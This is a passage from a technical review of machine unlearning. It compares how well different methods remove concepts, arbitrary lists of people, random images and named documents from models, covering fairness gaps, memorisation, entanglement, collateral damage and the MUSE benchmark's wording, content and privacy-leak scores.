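A skewed list changes this balance. Suppose half of the men and half of the women in the training data are right-wing, and half of the right-wing men ask for erasure. One third of the remaining men are then right-wing, compared with half of the women. A model that learned these proportions correctly would have a gap of about 17 points between men and women, even if it retained nothing about the people who were erased.

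The table shows the gap after Orsingher and colleagues removed half of one group. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and FAUN is their own method.

| Group and model | Before | Retrained without the listed people | SimNPO | FAUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing men, Qwen2.5-VL | 4.25 | 30.42 | 6.61 | 0.18 |
| Right-wing men, Idefics3 | 7.08 | 22.00 | 25.19 | 1.02 |
| Adults with low net worth, Qwen2.5-VL | 4.35 | 17.65 | 7.30 | 7.10 |
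| Adults with low net worth, Idefics3 | 0.78 | 12.99 | 4.90 | 6.35 |

Retraining without the listed people produced the largest gap in three of the four cases. A model that behaves as if it had never seen those people will also learn the distorted proportions that their absence creates, so the operator has to choose between matching the retrained model and reducing the gap. Orsingher and colleagues judge forgetting by how close a method comes to the retrained model, but treat a gap of zero as the ideal for fairness.

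A small gap can also come from a damaged model. Training Qwen to answer "I don't know" about the listed adults with low net worth reduced the gap to 0.04, but it also reduced the share of correct answers about retained people from 67% to 17%, so little bias could show up in its answers.

FAUN combines gradient training with the linear operations from earlier sections. It takes a question about a retained person and adds a steering vector that moves the activation towards the average for one listed person. It then trains the model to give the retained person's answer anyway. The model learns to respond with someone else's details when its activations resemble the listed person's, and this change stays in the weights after the steering stops.

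Before calculating each vector, FAUN removes the directions along which the average of the whole forget set stands out most, on the assumption that they carry the trait the listed people share. This step accounts for most of the improvement in fairness. The gap for right-wing men on Qwen was 23.32 without it, and 18.28 with an ordinary form of the projection that ignores the forget set's average.

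Despite the improvement, unlearning still damaged the model's knowledge of other people. When FAUN removed the right-wing men from Qwen, correct answers about retained people fell from 67.2% to 57.6%. The model also still answered 34.8% of questions about the listed men correctly, twice the retrained model's share. With SimNPO, the model answered more questions about retained people correctly (61.8%), but it also answered 42.8% of questions about the listed men correctly.

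The researchers also tested a more mixed list, closer to what an operator might receive. It contained 10% of the people in the training data. Three quarters of them were right-wing men, and the rest were spread evenly over all groups. FAUN's gap rose to 8.15 points on this list, compared with 20.22 for SimNPO.

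## Whether a list is harder to isolate than a concept

Few experiments have removed both a concept and an arbitrary list from the same model. In the one described earlier, a projection worked much better on four whole image classes than on 1,000 random images. Other studies of image classifiers have found a similar contrast, but which target is harder depends on what counts as successful forgetting. A random list can be easier if the aim is to match a model retrained without it, but harder if the aim is to change how the model treats the listed items without affecting similar ones.

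### Whole classes and random images

*CoUn* (Khalil, Setayesh and Li, 2025) trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, leaving out all the trucks for one and a random 10% of all the images for the other. The first network had no trucks in its training data, so it labelled none of the missing trucks correctly. It labelled 69% of them as cars, 13% as planes and 13% as ships. The second was trained on thousands of other trucks, and it labelled 97.42% of the missing ones correctly.

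Khalil and colleagues describe forgetting a class as the simpler task, because a whole class overlaps less with the retained images. Training the original network a little longer on everything except trucks was enough to make it stop recognising them. The same method seemed to work even better on the random images. When those were left out, the shares of omitted trucks that the network labelled as trucks, cars, planes or ships differed from the retrained network's by an average of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.65 points when the whole class was left out.

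However, the random list required very little change. If the original network labelled all its training trucks correctly, retraining changed about 2.6% of the labels and the extra training changed about 1.9%. Both methods changed all the labels when the whole class was removed.

A network retrained without a random set of images should do about as well on those images as on new ones, since it has seen neither. Khalil and colleagues' results support this. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly after a random 10% was removed.

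| Images and network | Retrained network, removed images | Retrained network, new images | Original network after extra training, removed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 61.3 | 61.9 | 89.2 |

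CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, which makes it harder for a network to label an image it wasn't trained on. More of the original network's correct answers therefore depend on training on that particular image, and the extra training eliminated only some of those correct answers. The vision transformer still labelled 89.2% of the removed images correctly, compared with only 61.3% for a retrained one.

Facts about people are more like the last row of the table than the first. Training on other trucks helps a network recognise a truck left out of its training data, but reading about other chemists doesn't reveal where a particular chemist was born. When Orsingher and colleagues retrained a model without the listed men, it could no longer answer most of the questions about them that it had previously got right. Removing a list of people therefore requires changing a model far more than removing a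 random list of trucks does.

### Memorised examples and worst-case lists

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested this difference using an existing measure called the *memorisation score*. For a training example i, the score is

mem(i) = P(correct | trained with i) − P(correct | trained without i).

An ordinary truck scores close to zero. If a model gives a judge's birthplace correctly 90% of the time after training on the judge's biography and 5% of the time without it, the birthplace scores 0.85, the difference between the two rates. The judge's law degree would score much lower, because the model could guess that any judge has one.

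Zhao and colleagues made forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium or high scores. Most unlearning methods came closest to the retrained network on the low-scoring set, where even the unmodified network did well. Methods that train the network on wrong labels showed the opposite pattern, because they made the network fail on typical images that a retrained network would still get right.

Most real lists would contain images with a mixture of memorisation scores, so Zhao and colleagues also tried sorting the forget set into three parts and unlearning them in turn, starting with the least memorised. They measured how closely the unlearned network's accuracy matched a retrained network's on forgotten, retained and new images, with 1 as a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, extra training on the retained images scored 0.849 when applied to the whole list at once, 0.937 on the sorted parts and 0.712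 on three random parts. Erasure requests that arrive one at a time are more like the random parts, so an operator might get better results by collecting and sorting them first.

*Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searched for the forget sets that are hardest to unlearn. Its algorithm alternates between unlearning a candidate set and shifting the set towards images that the network still labels correctly. A network retrained without the 10% of CIFAR-10 that the algorithm chose labelled all of the removed images correctly, compared with 94.7% of the removed images when the 10% was random. The algorithm chose many blonde women from a collection of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour. Blonde hair is common among the women in that collection, so the network could learn to recognise it from the remaining photographs.

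These sets are the "worst case" only if forgetting means getting the images wrong. If the goal is to match retraining, leaving the network unchanged works best. Methods that used wrong labels to try to force mistakes badly damaged the network. With one of them, accuracy on new images was 87% after unlearning a random set and 72% after unlearning the worst-case set, while the retrained network scored above 94% both times.

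An operator may face the same problem with people. If a regulator wants a model to stop stating that a particular judge studied law, retraining it without the judge's biography wouldn't be enough, because the model could still infer this from the judge's profession. Forcing a different answer could make the model less accurate about other judges.

### How entangled a random list is

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether unlearning gets harder when the forget set and retain set overlap inside the network. Their *entanglement score* is

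ES = (V_F + V_R) / [½(‖μ_F − μ‖² + ‖μ_R − μ‖²)].

V_F is the average squared distance between the forgotten items' activations and their own average, μ_F. V_R and μ_R are the same quantities for the retained items, and μ is the average activation over all items. The score is high when both sets are spread out and their averages are close together.

On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues built three forget sets of 3,000 images with average entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every unlearning method did worse on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one, and methods that use wrong labels had the largest drop. They suggest that when a forgotten image and a retained image have similar activations, teaching the network a wrong label for the forgotten image also makes it apply that label to the retained one.

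A random list of the same size should be more entangled than any of these sets. Its members are as spread out as the whole dataset, so V_F and V_R are both about V, the overall spread. For a short list of k items, the squared distance between μ_F and μ is about V/k, while μ_R is almost equal to μ. The score is therefore about 2V divided by V/(2k), or 4k, for any model and any number of dimensions. A random list of 50 people would score about 200, and 3,000 random images would score about 12,000. For a concept, the two averages stay apart as the number of examples grows, so the score levels off.

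Yet unlearning methods often do well on random images, as the CIFAR-10 row of the earlier table shows. This is probably because few of the images are memorised. Entanglement makes it hard to change the model's behaviour on the listed items alone, and memorisation determines how much that behaviour has to change. Random images are highly entangled, but most are not memorised. A whole class is less entangled than a random set but requires a lot of change. Arbitrary lists of people are likely to be both entangled and memorised.

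### Damage to items of the same kind

Dolgova and Stich compared an unlearned network with a retrained one on individual images to find damage that averages hide. They deleted half of the couch photographs in CIFAR-100, which makes the task more like a list target than a concept target, because the retained half shows the same kind of object. Comparing against the retrained network also excludes any loss caused only by having fewer couch photographs to learn from. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly.

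| Method | Deleted couches | Retained couches | New couches | All retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 99.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 98.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 99.6 |
| Random labels | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 94.6 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 99.4 |

Gradient ascent damaged the retained couches about as much as the deleted ones. The network correctly labelled 66.6% of the retained couches and 68.6% of the deleted ones, so the method had failed to separate the list from the other couches. The overall score hardly fell because couches make up only about 0.5% of the retained images. *Influence unlearning*, which estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images, had a similar problem.

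The last method in the table is Dolgova and Stich's own. They argue that much of the damage comes from training the network towards answers that a retrained network wouldn't give. To estimate what a retrained network would answer, they train a small "teacher" network on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones. They then train the main network to copy the teacher's answers on the deleted images and to keep answering correctly on the retained ones.

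The teacher had to be trained on similar images. When it was trained on random retained images instead, the main network labeled only 20.0% of the deleted couches correctly, compared with 47.4% after retraining.

For the judge, a comparable teacher might learn from the biographies of other judges and predict a likely birthplace. But all the deleted couches belonged to one class, so one teacher was enough. Dolgova and Stich expect that a more varied forget set may need several teachers. A list of 50 unrelated people could need a separate group of similar people for almost every person on it.

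They also check for neighbours at risk by taking one step of gradient ascent on a copy of the network and seeing which retained images lose the most accuracy. Like the gradient comparison in PrivUn, this works only for neighbours the operator already knows of.

### Separating biology during training

Comparisons between forget sets can't establish that entanglement itself causes damage, because the sets also differ in other ways. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and unlearning methods the same and changed only the model. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia, each with a different degree of separation between biology and other subjects.

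They created the separation with a training method called *selective gradient masking*. In each of the model's 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. The method then treats text in one of three ways:

- Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, update only the reserved parameters.
- For a random 10% of the other text, the method sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
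- The remaining text updates every parameter as usual.

One model had no such training, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. Three measures of the distance between activations confirmed that biology moved further from the rest as this share grew, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%.

Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from every model without using information about which parameters they had reserved. They compared the damage to other subjects once the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4. With a version of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set, the most separated models were damaged about a quarter as much as the ordinary model. The ratio was the same for RMU, which pushes the activations for biology text in random directions and keeps those for other text in place.

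The third method, weight divergence regularisation, trains on the retain set and pushes the weights away from their starting values. The ordinary model's loss was only about 1.3 times that of the most separated models, and the difference was within the margin of error. This method never uses the biology text, which may be why separation helped it least.

The researchers also tested the models on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology and which the unlearning methods didn't try to protect. With gradient ascent, the ordinary model again lost about four times as much as the most separated ones. With weight divergence regularisation, the models came in the same order, but the differences were small. With RMU there was no clear order, but it did so little damage to any model that a real difference would have been hard to detect.

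This is the most direct evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage, although masking may also have changed the models in other ways. The experiment doesn't show that a developer could separate an arbitrary list like this. Biology articles share vocabulary and ideas, so a small group of neurons can learn something useful for all of them. Fifty unrelated people would give those neurons only 50 sets of separate facts. The developer would also need the list before training, whereas erasure requests arrive afterwards. (Some training methods try to keep individual documents separate from the start.)

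*Grokking*, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data, may also reduce entanglement. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, unlearned part of two CIFAR-10 classes from networks saved before and after this point. With one method, a small network saved before grokking still labelled 25.07% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 3.70% for the version saved after. Liang and Li count the lower figure as better, but a network retrained without those images would still recognise most of them from others in the same class, so by that standard 3.70% is far too low. The later networks were also better classifiers before unlearning, so it is difficult to credit the improvement to lower entanglement alone.

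### How damage falls with distance

To build RippleBench, Rinberg and colleagues took 584 topics from a test of hazardous biology knowledge and found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each in an embedding model. They used another language model to write five questions about each article. For each unlearning method, they plotted the average loss of accuracy against distance from the target. They also showed people pairs of articles, one close to a topic and one distant, and asked which was closer. People's answers agreed with the embedding model 85–97% of the time.

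The eight methods produced different curves. ELM trains a model to respond as if it knew nothing about the subject, and models trained this way recovered smoothly with distance. TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance. ELM's curve was almost the same on Llama, Mistral, Zephyr and Yi models, which suggests that its shape depends more on the method than on the model. An operator could learn something about a method from tests on other models.

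The ideal curve for a list would drop sharply at the target and show no loss anywhere else. Some of the results resemble this curve, but the models had mainly lost the ability to answer particular wordings of questions. They did much worse on the original hazardous questions than on questions about the nearest topics, but they also did better on new questions about the same hazardous topics than on the original ones.

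A random list also has more neighbours outside it than a concept of the same size. Suppose each of the 1,000 people in the running example has 10 near neighbours. If the 50 listed people were all marine biologists, most of their neighbours would be on the list too. If an operator had chosen them at random, the chance that an unlisted person has at least one listed near neighbour would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, which would put about 380 of the 950 unlisted people at risk. In a population of a million, a random list of 50 would put about 500 people at risk.

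Distance between Wikipedia articles may also be a poor guide to whose details a model forgets. In PrivUn, closeness in the email network barely predicted this.

### Well-connected facts

The same removal method may also affect members of a list differently. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) tested whether facts with many connections to other facts are harder to remove, using questions about the Harry Potter books and about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. The senators are named people, but they are also a concept target because they all held the same office.

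Shah and colleagues built a network of the people, places and things that appear together in the source texts. They scored each question by adding up a contribution from each name in it, multiplied by 0.85 for every step between that name and the nearest central figure. Questions with many well-connected names score highest.

Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The researchers then tried two unlearning methods. The first trains the model to continue prompts about the target with generic text. It reduced the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33, so well-connected facts were still more likely to survive. The second combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing answers on other subjects. It made well-connected facts more likely to disappear, with correlations between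 −0.14 and −0.25 across every model and both subjects.

Shah and colleagues tested for a causal link by rewriting questions to include more or fewer names. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after.

| Change to the question | After training on generic text | After gradient ascent with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| More names | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| Fewer names | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

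The researchers conclude that connections between facts affect what survives unlearning, but their results may have simpler explanations. Extra names can give clues to the answer, which would help a model that still has the knowledge. Gradient ascent may also have taught the model to stop answering when a question contains names from the forget set, in which case removing those names would bring the answers back. The researchers checked that each rewritten question kept its meaning, but this doesn't rule out either effect.

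If the pattern holds for other lists, an operator can't expect one setting to work equally well for a celebrity and a retired judge. It may remove the celebrity's details from the model but leave the judge's in place, or the reverse. The study didn't measure damage to the model's information about unlisted people.

### A lower limit on damage from overlap

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tried to prove in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that overlap between concepts makes some damage unavoidable whatever the method. Their theorem concerns image generators. They record the average activation in one cross-attention layer at one drawing step, and define a concept's *region* as the set of these activations from all prompts that produce a picture of it. The overlap κ is the share of the target's slightly enlarged region that also lies in the enlarged regions of other concepts.

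Suppose an edit reduces the chance of drawing a horse to at most ε for every prompt. Let γ be the average distance that the edit moves the activations for other concepts. The theorem states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

The first assumption is that the chance of drawing a horse changes by at most L for each unit the activation moves. To reduce that chance from 1 to ε, an edit must therefore move the activation by at least (1 − ε)/L. The second assumption is that an edit must move every activation in the horse region by some minimum distance. Some donkey prompts have activations in that region, so the edit moves those too. If κ is above zero, no edit can remove horses completely and leave everything else unchanged.

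The second assumption is close to the result it is used to prove. It applies to every prompt with an activation in the horse region, including those that produce pictures of donkeys, although removing horses doesn't obviously require changing those pictures. Wang and colleagues support the assumption with measurements from six methods for erasing horses. In one example, the edit moved activations for horses by an average of 15.8, those for neighbouring concepts by 8.8 and those for unrelated concepts by 3.1.

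They also tested thirteen methods on five targets. The table shows some of the averages. Erasure is the percentage of direct requests for the target that no longer produce it. The unedited model scores 100 on the other two measures.

| Method | Type | Erasure | Neighbouring concepts | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Closed-form edit | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| RECE | Closed-form edit | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
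| TRUST | Fine-tuning | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| CPE | Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| STEREO | Fine-tuning against attacks | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

No method scored both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbouring concepts. The two closed-form edits fall at different points on the same trade-off as the gradient-based methods, so linearity doesn't seem to be the main cause of the trade-off.

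STEREO did more damage to neighbouring concepts when the estimated overlap, κ, was higher. Their score was 32 when the target was a castle (κ = 0.27) and 2 when it was a dog (κ = 0.89). The trend was much weaker across five further targets, where the average score of four methods fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The estimates also vary with the drawing step and the model. The castle's κ was 0.77 at an earlier step and 0.72 in a newer model.

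Wang and colleagues tested only objects and animals, and they name identities as one of the targets still untested. Their theorem also fits a list of people badly. It measures overlap as a share of the target's region, but damage as an average over the prompts for everything else. The proof can connect the two only if the affected prompts make up at least a share κ of those other prompts. This could hold for horses if many of the other concepts are similar animals. If the judge's brother is the only person affected out of 950, the condition could easily fail, and the average damage could be close to zero even though the model loses most of its information about him.

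The argument does carry over to individual pairs. If the brother's activations lie inside the judge's region, an edit that moves everything in that region will move his too. This is true whether the judge is the only person on the list or all 50 are judges. A list of people with no close neighbours could therefore be easier to remove cleanly than a concept such as "dog", even though its members have nothing in common.

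## Lists of documents and the trace of having been trained on

A court order can list three hundred documents, but the facts in them may also appear in thousands of unlisted ones. Suppose one of the three hundred is a newspaper article about the judge's appointment, which other newspapers also reported in unlisted articles. A model that never saw the listed article could still learn from the others which court the judge joined. An operator who has to remove the judge from the model wants it to lose such facts wherever it learned them, but if the operator only has to remove the article, the model should lose only what came from that article.

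Removing a document can mean removing its wording, its content or the trace of having trained on it. If the wording is gone, the model can't continue the document word for word. Removing the content means the model can't answer questions that it could answer only because it trained on the document. Once the trace is removed, nobody can tell from the model that the document was in its training data. A music publisher may care only about the wording, while a patient may care most about the trace. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that evidence of a patient's record in a diagnostic model's training data could link the patient to the disease.

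### Detecting what a model trained on

Training membership is the closest thing to a purely arbitrary list that a network might plausibly represent. If a developer shuffles a collection of texts and trains on half of them, no property of the texts separates the halves, but training adjusts the weights to fit one half, which may leave a trace that a probe can detect. A model that trained on the three hundred listed documents also trained on millions of others, however, so the trace can't show which ones the court named.

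In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish texts a model had trained on from texts it hadn't. They compared the probes with a classifier that used only word frequencies and other surface statistics. They also retrained the probes on shuffled labels, a form of control task that should give an AUROC near chance (0.5).

The test for Qwen2-7B used Wikipedia, with training texts from before a cutoff date and the others from after it. The best layer reached an AUROC of 0.78, well above the text-only classifier. The test for Tulu 3, whose post-training data is public, compared conversations and instructions that the developers had included with others that they had held out. The highest scores on the two collections were 0.553 and 0.605.

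The first result may reflect the texts' dates, which are a concept the model could represent. Every text the model trained on is older than every text it didn't, so a probe that detects references to recent events would do well without finding any trace of training. The text-only classifier doesn't rule this out, because the model's activations probably contain more information about when a text was written than word frequencies do. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule it out either, since that removes their correlation with date as well as with training. A better check would be to repeat the test on a model trained on both groups of texts, or on neither. If the probe still scored about 0.78, it would be detecting the date.

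The Tulu 3 AUROCs are less open to this objection but too low to be useful for detection. If the scores for training texts and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen texts would correctly flag only about 2.6% of training texts at an AUROC of 0.605, and about 11% at 0.78.

Dai and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment. They randomly split a set of olympiad maths problems into two groups, fine-tuned Tulu 2 on one group, and trained a probe to tell the groups apart. Depending on the layer, the probe scored between 0.29 and 0.55 before fine-tuning and between 0.30 and 0.55 afterwards. A test that used only the model's loss on each problem reached 0.61. With only 32 problems per group in each run, the experiment could easily have missed a weak trace in the activations.

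### Information that is present but not used

The loss may show a trace that a probe misses because the loss measures the model's output, while a probe measures what can be decoded from its activations. Dai and colleagues measured how well a linear probe could predict the next word from one layer's activations, which they call *decodable* information. They then replaced the probe with the model's own output matrix to measure *used* information. In early layers, the probe could predict something about the next word, but the output matrix did worse than guessing from word frequencies. The output matrix caught up in later layers.

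The trace would appear as a difference between how much each measure changed on training texts and how much it changed on other texts. Ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems raised decodable information in the deep layers by 0.042 nats more for the training problems than for other problems, and used information by 0.182 nats more (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Another method, which rewards a model for reconstructing suspected training texts, produced a difference of up to 0.20 nats in used information but no comparable difference in decodable information. Much of the trace therefore seems to lie in how the model turns its activations into predictions, where a probe on the activations may not find it.

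The trace also depends on how the model was trained on a document. Two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on a set of problems raised the AUROC of the loss-based test on Qwen2-7B from 0.491 to 0.908. With reinforcement learning on the same problems, which rewarded correct final answers, the AUROC was only 0.494. That training still raised accuracy on those problems from 14.1% to 17.0%, while accuracy on the others fell from 13.2% to 8.8%.

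A steering vector for training membership worked poorly. Dai and colleagues subtracted the average activation for unseen texts from the average for training texts, then repeated the calculation on resampled texts to check whether the direction was stable. The average cosine between the resulting directions was 0.96 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0.44 to 0.54 after the reward-based method. Chance alone would give about 0.5 if activations vary in many dimensions, because each resample keeps the chance differences in the original sample and adds about as much noise of its own. Adding the stable direction at four layers raised the AUROC for detecting training texts to only 0.60.

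### Where memorised passages are stored

Experiments with small networks suggest that memorised items are seldom stored in separate places. If each passage had its own place in the network, an operator could delete the listed ones and leave the rest.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers. The wrong answers follow no rule, so the network had to memorise an arbitrary list. It did so while still adding correctly elsewhere. Even for a memorised sum such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143, an intermediate layer often contained 5, the first digit of the correct answer (5485), and the last layer replaced it with the memorised 7, so the network wasn't simply looking up the wrong answer.

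In a second task, the network answered two-step questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" When Du and colleagues used projections to remove the mentor's identity from the activations, the network also became worse at recalling memorised wrong answers, although it didn't need this information to produce them. Memorisation appeared to build on the network's general reasoning and to draw on many parts of the input.

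Memorised prose is harder to remove from a model than memorised random text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 short stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then tried to find the neurons responsible for the memorised text and switch them off. One method removed the random strings with little damage to the model but left much of the ordinary prose. Another increased the loss on both kinds of text but did more damage to the model's general ability.

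They also prove that training can favour this kind of entanglement in a simple linear network, where gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest weights. Storing a correction of size Δ in its own direction adds Δ² to the total squared size of the weights. Spreading the correction over directions the network already uses can add less, so training doesn't give the passage its own direction. The proof makes strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights, but it explains how a network could entangle a passage with general knowledge even when it has room to store them separately.

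In larger models, memorised passages are easier to suppress together than one by one. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL, chosen because the model didn't need them to predict Wikipedia text. Given the first 32 tokens of each memorised passage, the model then reproduced the next 32 exactly for 473 passages, down from 5,540. Its predictions on Wikipedia text improved slightly. Using a different benchmark to choose the heads gave a different set, and switching those off also suppressed memorised text. The researchers conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads. This offers no obvious way to suppress three hundred passages and keep the other five thousand.

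Rare passages might be easier to separate. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data with those that occurred five times or fewer. On average, training on other text tended to erase the frequent passages, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep them. It had almost no effect on the rare ones, whose gradients were nearly at right angles to the updates from other text. The formula for a single gradient step therefore implies that removing a rare passage should do little damage to other text on average. The study sampled only 32 passages of each kind and didn't test whether removing one passage leaves another intact. Changing a small set of influential parameters, mostly in the lower layers, stopped the final model from reciting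 memorised passages.

*Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises earlier searches for memorised text. One found an attention head in the lower layers that was strongly associated with memorised paragraphs. Another found that particular words early in a passage trigger the rest, and the model's general language ability fills the gaps. A full paragraph seems to depend on many such triggers, although a single fact may have one main location.

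### Removing named books and news articles

MUSE, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, scores wording, content and the trace of training separately. Its first collection is BBC news articles published after the model's original training, divided at random into articles to forget, articles to retain and articles the model never sees. The forget set is therefore close to an arbitrary list. In the second collection, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan wiki about them. The novels are a list of named works, but they share a fictional world and a vocabulary.

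The wording score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the original. The content score compares its answers to questions about the text with the correct ones. For the trace, Lee and colleagues use the probabilities that the model gives to each text to try to distinguish forgotten articles from unseen ones, and calculate

PrivLeak = (AUROC after unlearning − AUROC after retraining) / AUROC after retraining,

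expressed as a percentage. Before unlearning, the score on the news articles is near −100, because the articles still look like training data. A score near zero matches a model retrained without them. If unlearning makes the articles look stranger than text the model has never seen, the score becomes positive. The retrained model's AUROC on news was 0.47, so a PrivLeak of 108 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98, and an attacker could identify nearly all the forgotten articles by how unfamiliar they look.

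A model can still score above zero on questions about documents whose content has been successfully removed. The retrained model scored 33.1 on questions about news articles it had never seen and 28.9 on questions about the novels, compared with 63.9 and 59.4 for the original models. Some of the answers can be found in other texts or general knowledge, which an operator has no reason to remove.

Several later methods use this benchmark:

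- GROM, from Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, is a closed-form weight edit that lowers the probability of words distinctive of the forget set.
- Nullify, from Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nullify*, leaves the weights alone and steers activations towards "I don't know".
- *RA²* (2026) presents an unlearning method designed to protect knowledge close to the forget set.

The last column of the table gives the content score for the retain set.

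| Collection and method | Wording | Content | PrivLeak | Retained content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| News, retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| News, gradient ascent with retain-set training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| News, NPO with retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| News, GROM | 15.7 | 24.0 | −3.8 | 26.4 |
| News, Nullify | – | 27 | −5.2 | 51 |
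| Novels, original model | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Novels, retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Novels, NPO with retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8 | 22.8 |
| Novels, GROM | 2.4 | 36.9 | −0.2 | 65.6 |
| Novels, RA² | 12.9 | 26.3 | −58.2 | 56.6 |

In practice, a method can remove wording, content or trace without removing the others. NPO removed almost all the wording of the news articles but left most of the content. RA² brought wording and content for the novels slightly below the retrained model's level, yet its PrivLeak was no better than the original model's. The kind of training text also affects the results. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) trained its method only on continuations of the news articles, and the method compared better with its rivals on wording than on content.

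Some methods remove too much. *SAUL* (2026) reports a content score of 0.8 for the novels after unlearning, compared with 28.9 for the retrained model. This gap suggests that the unlearned model also lost facts it would have learned from the fan wiki alone. It scored 48.3 on the wiki itself.

GROM reduced retained content in related text by about 2% for the novels and by about half for the news. Batorski and colleagues call the novels the more entangled test because the wiki covers the same stories, but the news can be harder because of how GROM computes its edit. Like MEMIT, it solves a least-squares problem to find an edit that should leave the layer's output unchanged for retained keys and shift it away from each forgotten word. GROM multiplies that shift by one minus the ratio of the word's frequency in the retain set to its frequency in the forget set, with a minimum of zero. A word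 twice as common in the forget set as in the retain set therefore gets half the full shift, and a word equally common in both gets none.

"Hogwarts" is a distinctive word in the novels, although the wiki uses it too. Two random samples of BBC articles share most of their vocabulary, so the edit has fewer distinctive words to target. When Batorski and colleagues switched off the scaling, overall scores fell most on the benchmarks with the most shared vocabulary, including the news. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) found a similar contrast with another method. Scores on retained content fell from 0.569 to 0.380 for news but only from 0.420 to 0.400 for the novels, because retained news questions often resembled forgotten ones closely enough to trigger suppression.

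Nullify did much better on the news articles, so linear methods don't all fail on a random list of articles. It takes the activation h at the end of the prompt and adds αMh to the activations at every position. The matrix M first applies a projection like AlphaEdit's, which keeps the three quarters of directions that retained prompts use least. It then maps what remains of a forgotten prompt's activation to a fixed steering direction. On TOFU, removing the projection ruined the model's general performance.

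However, Zhai and colleagues fitted the projection to the retain set, so the result is little evidence about articles outside it. When they asked direct questions about forgotten material, the model still produced the exact answer to 25.3% of them, compared with 97.5% before steering and 8.5% after retraining. Like other steering methods, Nullify leaves the text in the weights.

A weight edit can also hide text without removing it. SimNPO reduced the wording score for the novels to zero, but storing the model's weights at a lower precision of 4 bits raised it to 72.5. The same change raised GROM's score only from 2.4 to 2.9. Batorski and colleagues take this as evidence that their edit, GROM, removes the text, although one test can't rule out other ways to recover it.

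In the original MUSE tests, unlearning did more damage when the list of documents was longer or the requests were repeated. Lee and colleagues enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and separately made the model forget four batches in sequence. In both cases, the model kept less of the content it was meant to retain when they used gradient ascent, NPO and their variants.

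*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that the benchmark checks only a very small share of the sentences the model has to forget. On a list of three hundred documents, such a test could miss dozens that the model still retains. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that current methods give no privacy guarantee that holds across random seeds. A PrivLeak near zero in one run may therefore not recur in another.

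### Giving documents their own neurons

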